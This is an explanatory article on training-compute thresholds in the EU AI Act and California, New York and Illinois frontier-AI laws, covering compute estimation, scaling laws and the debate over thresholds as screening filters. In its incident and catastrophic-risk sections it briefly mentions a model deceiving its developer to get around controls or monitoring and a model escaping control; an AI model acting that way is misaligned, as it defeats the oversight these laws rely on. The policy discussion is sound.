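# Training-compute thresholds for AI oversight: early warning and the cost to innovation

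## What is a compute threshold, and what happens when a model crosses one?

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, set in law, above which an AI developer must meet requirements such as notifying a regulator, publishing a plan for handling severe risks, testing the model and reporting serious accidents. Below the threshold, developers have few or no duties under the law. The European Union sets the threshold for its most demanding rules at 10^25 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26, ten times as much.

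### Models and training

A model here is a very large mathematical function. A language model, the kind these laws mostly cover, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) that have been converted into numbers. It multiplies and adds these with other numbers stored in the model, called parameters, to predict the next token. Repeating this step many times produces a paragraph or a computer program. Most parameters are weights, which scale the signals passing between the neurons of a network, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

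These values start out random, and training changes them little by little until the predictions are good. In the first big stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text. At each point the model predicts the next token (the forward pass). Software then compares the prediction with the real token and works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error (the backward pass). It makes these changes and moves on to the next batch of text.

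A freshly pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they use the same predict-and-correct method on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task instead of copying example answers. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks whether code runs. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts, whereas pretraining uses text that already exists.

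### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications, used to train a model. The usual abbreviation for an operation is FLOP, short for floating-point operation, after the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. Chip makers rate their hardware in operations per second, so people easily mistake training compute for a speed, but a slow computer running for a year can reach the same total as a fast one running for a week.

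For a standard language model the total is simple to estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the common rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four, because the software has to work out how the error depends on the signals inside the network as well as on the parameters. The rule fits dense models, which use every parameter on every token. It overestimates compute for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, unless one counts only the parameters in use.

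Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is almost four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's. By the same formula, the model passed 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through pretraining. Its developer would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of the same size.

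The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware use, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak it achieved. One image generator in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at half that speed, the total is about 10^23 operations. The guidelines' figures for a newer chip, the H100, imply that the 3.8 × 10^25 example would take some 21 million chip-hours, or about three months on 10,000 chips. Neither method is exact, and the Commission tolerates an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure, so an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 is compatible with a true total just over the 10^25 threshold.

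Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning, and generating private synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count safety testing, failed experiments that only inform the researchers, or the training of a larger "parent" model that a developer distills into a smaller one.

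The American statutes cover this much more briefly. They count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and they do not mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have different compute totals under different laws.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU applies its AI Act using two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 operations, comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act itself. Reaching it suggests that a model is "general-purpose", meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This threshold applies only to models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. Under the guidelines, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model may be general-purpose even if its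 training took fewer than 10^23.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with these capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk, the category with the heaviest duties. The Commission can also decide to put a model below the threshold in this category.

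The three US state laws share a template, and California's came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) that was trained using more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The revenue figure only determines who has those heavier duties, although CSIS treats it as a condition for being covered at all.

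New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers of leading models will operate in all three states. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills pending.

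The main duties in SB 53 have applied since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its central duties do not apply until 2028.

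| Law | Line and what counts | Who is covered | Notice to authorities | Safety framework and testing | Incident reports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative); operations that directly update the parameters | Providers of models that generate language, or images or video from text | None at this line | Technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content; no risk testing | None at this line | European Commission |
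| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25; all computation that contributes to capabilities | Providers placing the model on the EU market, wherever they are based | Within two weeks of reaching the line or learning that the model will reach it | Model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, cybersecurity | Serious incidents | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | All frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | None for a training run; large developers send regular summaries of risk from internal use | All: transparency report at release. Large: published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | AGORA |
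| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California | As in California, except academic research at accredited New York universities | As in California; large developers also file a company disclosure statement every two years | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New York State Senate |
| Illinois act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California; large developers also file a yearly company disclosure statement | As in California, with the framework and a yearly independent audit from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Illinois General Assembly |

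### Crossing the line in Europe

Suppose a company plans the 3.8 × 10^25 model today and means to sell access to it in the EU. The Commission expects the company to estimate the total compute before pretraining begins, because developers have to plan large runs and reserve hardware well ahead. If the estimate is above 10^25, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the company arrived at it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company has to keep monitoring the total, because later training can still raise it above the threshold.

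In its notice, the company may argue that its model is an exception and does not belong in the category. The company must prove this, and can use forecast or actual test scores to show that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a powerful model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of the company's duties rather than grounds for exemption. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides, and end only if it accepts the argument.

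If a model stays in the category, the company must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. These duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission interprets as beginning with the large pretraining run. The Act says little about how to meet them. The details are in a code of practice that companies may choose to sign. According to CSIS, the code includes a written safety and security framework and deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to someone's health or property.

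These obligations have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

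A different rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary, explains that such a company normally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations instead.

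### Crossing the line in the United States

At 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same model triggers no requirements in the three states. If the company then trains a successor with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts the run, but none of the state laws requires it to tell an authority that the run is happening. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois cover the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, not its training runs.

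The first document about the new model itself is usually the transparency report, which the company must publish when it releases the model or earlier. A smaller developer has to give only a few basic facts, including the release date, the intended uses and contact details. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

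None of these statutes prescribes a particular test. A large developer writes its own framework, sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publishes the framework and must by law follow it. The framework must also cover use of the model inside the company. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another schedule. These summaries can alert a state to a dangerous model before its release, but only if the developer has assessed the model. The state can also learn of a danger from an incident report, which may concern a model still in internal use, or from an employee. California and Illinois protect employees who report such dangers. Illinois, unlike the other two states, also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply.

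The statutes list four kinds of critical safety incident. Three become reportable only after harm has happened: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with the weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth, which can be reported to an authority before anyone gets hurt, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

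The penalties are much smaller than the European ones. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and those in New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In New York and Illinois, the main penalty clauses name only large frontier developers, so a smaller company whose model crosses the 10^26 threshold must produce transparency and incident reports but faces no fine under those clauses if it doesn't.

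### Warning in time, without burdening harmless work

In a finding in SB 53, California's Legislature said it wanted to track the frontier of AI and alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." The European Commission likewise describes the EU's AI Act as promoting innovation while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It wanted its criterion to be simple to check because so many companies would have to check it.

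The aims conflict wherever the threshold is set. A lower threshold covers more of the models that might be dangerous, but it also causes more false alarms, which are harmless models whose developers must do the paperwork and testing anyway. Raising the threshold spares those developers but leads to more missed models, dangerous ones that no overseer hears about. Similarly, a duty that begins with the training plan gives an overseer more lead time than one that begins at release, but it also applies to models that nobody has been able to test yet. The gap between the European and American thresholds is large in practice. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2026, three models had passed 10^26 and around fifteen more lay between 10^25 and 10^26.

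Lawmakers have added provisions to soften the effects of the threshold they choose. In Europe, a provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it shouldn't be covered, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The revenue test in the American laws exempts small companies from the heavier duties, however much computation they use. California cannot designate individual models below the threshold, as the Commission can. Its Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

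## Why would the size of a training run warn of danger?

The lawmakers who set these thresholds treated a large amount of training compute, the arithmetic used to train a model, as a reason to look at the model more closely. Arithmetic is harmless by itself. The reasoning is that more of it makes a model better at prediction, which lets the model do more things, some of them dangerous. There is also a practical claim that an overseer can learn the compute figure before the model exists and check it without seeing the developer's secrets.

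Heim and Koessler make the case at length in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, writing from the Institute for Law & AI, make a similar case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

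### From compute to ability

Researchers measure how badly a model predicts with a number called loss. They usually calculate it on text that they kept out of the training data, so that memorizing doesn't help. When developers add parameters and training data together, and so use more compute, loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call the formula for this curve a scaling law. In its simplest form it is

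loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by the same percentage. If b were 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute would cut loss by about 11 percent, and the next 11 percent would take ten times as much again.

The evidence for this step is good. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI fitted such a curve to smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss very accurately. The curve assumes that developers can keep finding enough data to match their compute. The same paper cites estimates that language models will use up all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, although synthetic text, private collections and images could postpone that.

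Predicting a model's abilities from its loss is much less reliable. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations and kept rising. Researchers call such jumps emergent abilities, and they disagree about whether the jumps are real. Skeptics attribute them to how the tests are scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it will get the whole answer right only about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). If it improves steadily to 90 percent per digit, its score for whole answers jumps to 59 percent. Pistillo and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, as when a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't, so abilities will probably keep seeming to appear suddenly. On a few tasks, larger models did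 worse than smaller ones, though on some of these, performance improved again with further scaling.

Training compute predicts a model's overall ability fairly well, but it poorly predicts when the model will acquire a specific ability, such as helping someone build a weapon. No one can use a scaling law to show that danger begins at a particular figure, such as 10^25 FLOP.

### From ability to danger

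Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more risk from more capable models. First, many abilities are dual-use. For example, skill at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who attack. Second, people use a capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures do more damage. In a footnote, they concede that better models are also more accurate and harder to trick, which lowers risk, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

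Much of the risk also depends on factors outside the model: whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, how many malicious people have the means to use it, and how well institutions cope with an attack. The same model could be dangerous one year and manageable a few years later, even though its training compute is the same.

Compute is linked to risk through loss and ability, and the uncertainty in each link weakens the overall connection. In a made-up example where each of the three links has a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connects compute to risk, the correlation between the two is only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of compute as a measure, give no figures but call it "a very crude proxy for risk".

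The argument for using training compute as a warning sign is about large general-purpose models, and it may not hold at all for specialized ones. Researchers took MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs, and reversed its goal so that it looked for the most toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that the researchers predicted would be at least as deadly. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, also took very little compute to train compared with a leading language model. According to Heim and Koessler, biological design tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. A threshold low enough to catch these tools would cover a very large number of developers.

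### Knowing the figure early

Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so an overseer can ask how much compute a run will use before it starts. Forecasts of the finished model's capabilities are much less reliable, and forecasters disagree widely.

Outsiders can also check compute. Cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour and could use those records to estimate a run's total compute without seeing the model's design or training data. This check is weaker for a developer that owns its data centers, because no outside company has billing records for the run. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals for chips that record their own use, and note that the industry still has no standard way to measure and report compute.

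A developer could stay below the threshold by using less compute, but with the same methods this produces a worse model. It is easier to avoid oversight by getting a low score on a known benchmark. Developers could still get around a compute threshold by training several models that each fall below it and combining their outputs, or by renting chips in a country with laxer rules. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* raises a different worry, that a threshold gives developers one more reason to find methods that need less compute. That is true, but they already had a strong financial reason to do so. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip rental costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, on optimistic 2024 prices and without staff or experiments.

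The high cost of large training runs also makes compute thresholds appealing to lawmakers who want to spare small companies. A developer that can pay for such a run can probably pay for some paperwork. This becomes less true as chips get cheaper and more developers can afford to exceed the threshold.

### A filter with inspection behind it

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude measure but argue that it is the best available "initial filter". They say that the cruder a measure is, the less expensive and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. A company that crosses a compute threshold should therefore have to notify a regulator, test its model and assess the risks. The safeguards it must adopt should then depend on the test results. They make an exception for precautions that can't wait, such as protecting the weights from theft during training, but the company should be able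 to drop these if the model turns out to be harmless.

They want this to show regulators what is being built and to make companies put serious effort into understanding their own models. They think most AI law should have nothing to do with compute. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

Other fields also use simple measurements to decide what to examine more closely, though crossing a threshold doesn't prove that something is dangerous. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level before it does a full ecological risk assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its systemic risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025)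 cites the US rule that a bank with $250 billion in assets gets heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

The EU's AI Act does fairly well by this standard because a company can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. But crossing the threshold also triggers a duty to reduce risks, which goes further than Heim and Koessler would like unless the code of practice ties particular safeguards to test results. Unlike the EU, they would count only pretraining compute, because scaling laws describe pretraining and because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Those figures date from 2024, before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning.

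Pistillo and colleagues likewise want the threshold to be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". They mainly add a comparison with the obvious alternative, a rule that covers models based on what they can do in tests. Test scores measure danger more directly, but they shift with small changes in a question's wording, and they are too high if the questions leaked into the training data. Evaluators have no agreed set of tests, and outsiders need far more access to check a result than companies like to give. Tests can hardly prove that a model lacks an ability, even though they can show that it has one. Developers also can't know before training whether such a rule will apply to them.

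They also suggest that, even without a set threshold, a court could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm.

### Hooker's objection

The best-known criticism is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). It argues that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds will probably fail. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models, published it in July 2024. The main American threshold was then in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

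Much of the evidence consists of small models beating large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Hooker credits cleaner data, fine-tuning on instructions and training on the output of stronger models, all of which add little compute or even reduce it.

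This evidence is indirect because it ranks models by parameters, while training compute also depends on the number of tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as many tokens as a 176-billion-parameter model uses the same amount of compute. The small models that win are also newer than the large ones they beat, so the comparison shows that reaching a given level of ability takes less compute over time, not that smaller training runs produce the most capable models of the same age. In October 2024, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece on the AI news site Transformer, observed that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Improvement over time is still a serious problem for a threshold fixed in law, because a model with worrying abilities may be above the threshold today, while an equally capable one may be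 below it in a few years.

Some of Hooker's other points are harder to answer. Analysts often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, which is weak support for predictions several orders of magnitude beyond the data. Coding ability has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic. A model that has had safety training can have the same compute total as one that hasn't. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 as its threshold.

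The problem was again clearest in biology. The executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A model called xTrimoPGLM was trained with six times that much compute, and Hooker saw no sign that it was much riskier than earlier models. Galactica, a science model with some biological skills, probably fell outside the biology threshold because most of its training data was about other subjects.

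In an August 2024 version of their paper, Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges what thresholds are for and describes the existing laws inaccurately. Hooker would keep compute as one part of a risk index that also includes test results and is updated as the field changes. Heim and Koessler want test results too, but only at the second stage, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The two sides disagree mainly about whether compute alone is good enough for the first sorting.

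When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53, in September 2024, he raised the critics' question of whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on its actual risks. Transformer answered that someone still has to decide which models to examine, and that running expensive tests on every new model would crush startups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that were unlikely to be dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the expert report that Newsom then commissioned. They called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised policymakers to be ready to replace the metric itself as well as the threshold number.

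*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the objection and lists ways to make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute, including letting it reason for longer when it is in use. Heim and Koessler expected such gains to be gradual and unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. This is the assumption of theirs most open to doubt, because they wrote it just before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

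### The threshold as a screening test

A compute threshold can help decide which AI models to inspect thoroughly, much as doctors use a cheap screening test to decide who should have a better and more expensive one. Like a screening test, it can miss real cases and raise false alarms, in this case by missing dangerous models below the threshold and flagging models above it that aren't dangerous. "Dangerous" here means that a thorough inspection would find the model capable of severe harm.

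An invented example shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose developers finish 1,000 models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous:

- Six models took more than 10^26 operations, and four of these are dangerous.
- Another 24 took between 10^25 and 10^26, and three are dangerous.
- Another 70 took between 10^24 and 10^25, and two are dangerous.
- The other 900 took less than 10^24, and one is dangerous, a specialized biology tool.

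| Threshold (invented example) | Models above it | Dangerous models caught | Missed models | False alarms | Added false alarms per extra dangerous model caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | – |
| 10^25 | 30 | 7 | 3 | 23 | 7 |
| 10^24 | 100 | 9 | 1 | 91 | 34 |
| None: inspect every model | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 899 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 catches three more dangerous models but adds 21 false alarms, or seven for each model caught. The next step down adds 34 for each, and catching the last dangerous model adds 899. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad a missed model is compared with a false alarm. Thirty-four false alarms for each dangerous model may be acceptable if a false alarm means a short letter to a regulator, but even seven may be too many if it means months of testing and security work. This is why Heim and Koessler want the first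 duties to be light and the threshold to be higher where the duties are stricter.

The filter works in this example because the dangerous models are concentrated among those trained with the most compute. If compute were unrelated to danger, 1 percent of the models in every band would be dangerous, and the 30 models above 10^25 would include, on average, 0.3 dangerous ones instead of seven. In reality, nobody knows how many dangerous models each band contains. Heim and Koessler acknowledge high uncertainty about this, and it is the core of Hooker's complaint, restated in the terms of this example.

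The follow-up tests can also fail. If seven of ten dangerous models were above the 10^25 threshold and the tests identified only five of those seven, half of the ten would go unnoticed, because the threshold would miss three and the tests would miss two. Lowering the threshold would not help identify the two that the tests missed.

These counts also change from year to year. If better methods let developers build the three dangerous models in the 10^25 to 10^26 band with a tenth of the compute, a threshold of 10^25 would miss six models instead of three. At the same time, more developers can afford large runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that thresholds like the EU's would capture between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. A regulator with a fixed threshold may therefore have more missed models and more false alarms at once. Cohere's *The Limits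 of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, warns that investigating false alarms could draw safety staff away from harms that are already happening.

### What an overseer can know, and when

Lead time is the time between when a threshold alerts an overseer and when the model could do harm. A warning is of little use if it comes after that point. The table shows when an overseer could first have each signal, along with Heim and Koessler's rough ratings of how well it tracks risk and how easy it is to measure.

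| Signal | Earliest point | How well it tracks risk | Ease of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | Before training | Medium | High |
| Experts' estimate of the risk | Before training, in principle | High | Low |
| Loss | During training | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Capability tests | During or after training | Medium to high | Medium |
| Number of users | Usually after release | High for some risks, low for others | High |
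| Actual harm | After it happens | High | Low |

Only compute and expert estimates are available before training, and expert estimates are too laborious and too immature to use on every planned model. For the model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations described earlier, a notice at the planning stage would reach the European Commission at least three months before the end of pretraining on 10,000 chips, with fine-tuning and testing still to come. Capability tests can begin only once a model is partly trained. An overseer can judge from the number of users how far a failure could spread, but only after the model is released, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

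Harm can also become possible before release. Someone could steal the weights, or the developer could use the model internally. In those cases, a signal that arrives at release gives no advance warning.

An overseer who gets an early alert learns that someone is planning a large training run, but not what it will produce. The overseer can use the lead time to make sure that the developer is guarding the weights and to prepare the right tests. California, New York and Illinois don't get this lead time because they don't require notice of a training run.

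Pistillo and colleagues also describe a longer lead time. If a dangerous ability appears first in a very expensive model, and smaller developers can reproduce it only later, society has time in between to study the ability and build defenses. A threshold that caught the original model could then be useful even if it missed every cheap copy. Transformer proposes using thresholds this way deliberately, by testing each new generation of the largest models and raising the threshold if nothing dangerous turns up. The plan depends on the first dangerous model being a large one.

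## How is the number chosen, and who can change it?

The American threshold of 10^26 operations and the European one of 10^25 both date from the last months of 2023. The leading model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The American threshold was about five times that figure, and the European one about half.

### Where the numbers came from

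Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report the training run, their protections for the model's weights and their safety test results to the federal government. No model known at the time had used that much compute, so the order was aimed at the next generation. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which generally need far less compute.

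The order gives no reason for either number. One possible clue is that it also required reports on computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At 40 percent of peak speed, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the drafters may have had a month-long training run in mind. The federal reporting requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then California's lawmakers had borrowed the 10^26 figure.

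The European Union's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The European Commission explained at the time that the 10^25 threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. That is more explanation than the US government gave, but it only describes which products the threshold would cover. The tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds seems to come from a choice about whether to include the best model of the day.

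### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It used the executive order's 10^26 threshold, but only for models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

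Besides sparing small companies, the bill's cost condition would have let developers use more and more compute without being covered as computing got cheaper, with no vote by anyone. The bill adjusted its $100 million figure for inflation but not for falling compute prices. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate for 2024 was about $70 million in chip rental for 10^26 operations. At that price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and if prices halve, it buys 2.9 × 10^26.

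Developers of models above the threshold would have had much heavier duties than they do under today's state laws. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon, and from 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

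Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it selected models by size and cost. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the successor bill, reproduces much of his veto message. Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to large systems even for basic tasks.

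Newsom's point about specialized models is sound, as the biological and chemical design tools show. His point about use is weaker, because SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted weapon, and a model that can help build one is dangerous whatever its customers use it for. He also offered no other way to decide which untested models to check. He asked for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and commissioned an expert report.

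A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and no test of how a model is used. Its duties are lighter, mostly publishing documents and reporting accidents. A crude selection rule is easier to defend when it triggers only light duties, as Heim and Koessler also argued. Newsom's complaint about small, specialized models still applies to SB 53.

### Deciding where to put a threshold

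A legislator choosing a number has to decide whether to cover the models already on sale or only the ones developers will train next. After that, the choice is mostly about how far behind the leader a company must be before the law leaves it alone. If the compute of the largest training runs grows at a steady rate, the answer is

years behind the leader = log(leader's compute ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

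Suppose a legislator in 2023 knows that the leading model used 2 × 10^25 operations and expects the largest training runs to grow fourfold every year, close to the trend Epoch AI had measured. A threshold of 10^26 covers no models at first, and the leading company crosses it after about 14 months. After two years, the leader's runs use 3.2 × 10^26 operations. The 10^26 threshold then covers new models from companies up to ten months behind the leader, while a threshold of 10^25 covers those from companies up to two and a half years behind. Both ranges grow by one year every year. A fixed threshold that at first covers only a few leading companies will therefore later cover the middle of the industry, unless someone raises it.

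A safety margin, by contrast, requires a lower threshold. Suppose, to use invented figures, that experts think a worrying ability now appears at around 8 × 10^25 operations, and that better methods halve the compute needed for it every year. After three years, 10^25 operations will be enough. If the legislature revisits the threshold only every three years, a careful legislator would start at 10^25 and accept that, for most of that time, the law will cover many models without the ability. With yearly revisions, the threshold could start at 4 × 10^25. An agency that can change the threshold quickly can therefore set it higher, so that the law covers fewer models without the ability.

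The threshold's purpose determines whether it should rise or fall over time. If it is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, it should rise as the largest training runs grow. A threshold meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach that ability. The laws are not always clear about which purpose the threshold serves. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can leave the category because others have overtaken it, even if it is no less dangerous than before.

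Lawmakers have mostly used financial tests to decide which developers to spare. SB 1047 used the cost of the training run, SB 53 uses the developer's revenue, and the newest California proposal uses the developer's research spending. These tests leave out different companies. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little would have been covered by SB 1047's cost test but escapes the heavier duties of SB 53.

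### How many models will cross each threshold

A legislator who picks a fixed number is also betting on how many models will later exceed it. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. This is a 90 percent range, so they put a one-in-ten chance on the true figure falling outside it. For 10^26, their range is 45 to 148. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before.

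One way to forecast how many models will cross a compute threshold is to project how much compute the industry will devote to training, then divide it among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in past years. Both steps could fail. Fewer models than forecast will cross if developers shift chips from training models to running them, or if companies put most of their training compute into one or two enormous runs instead of spreading it over many.

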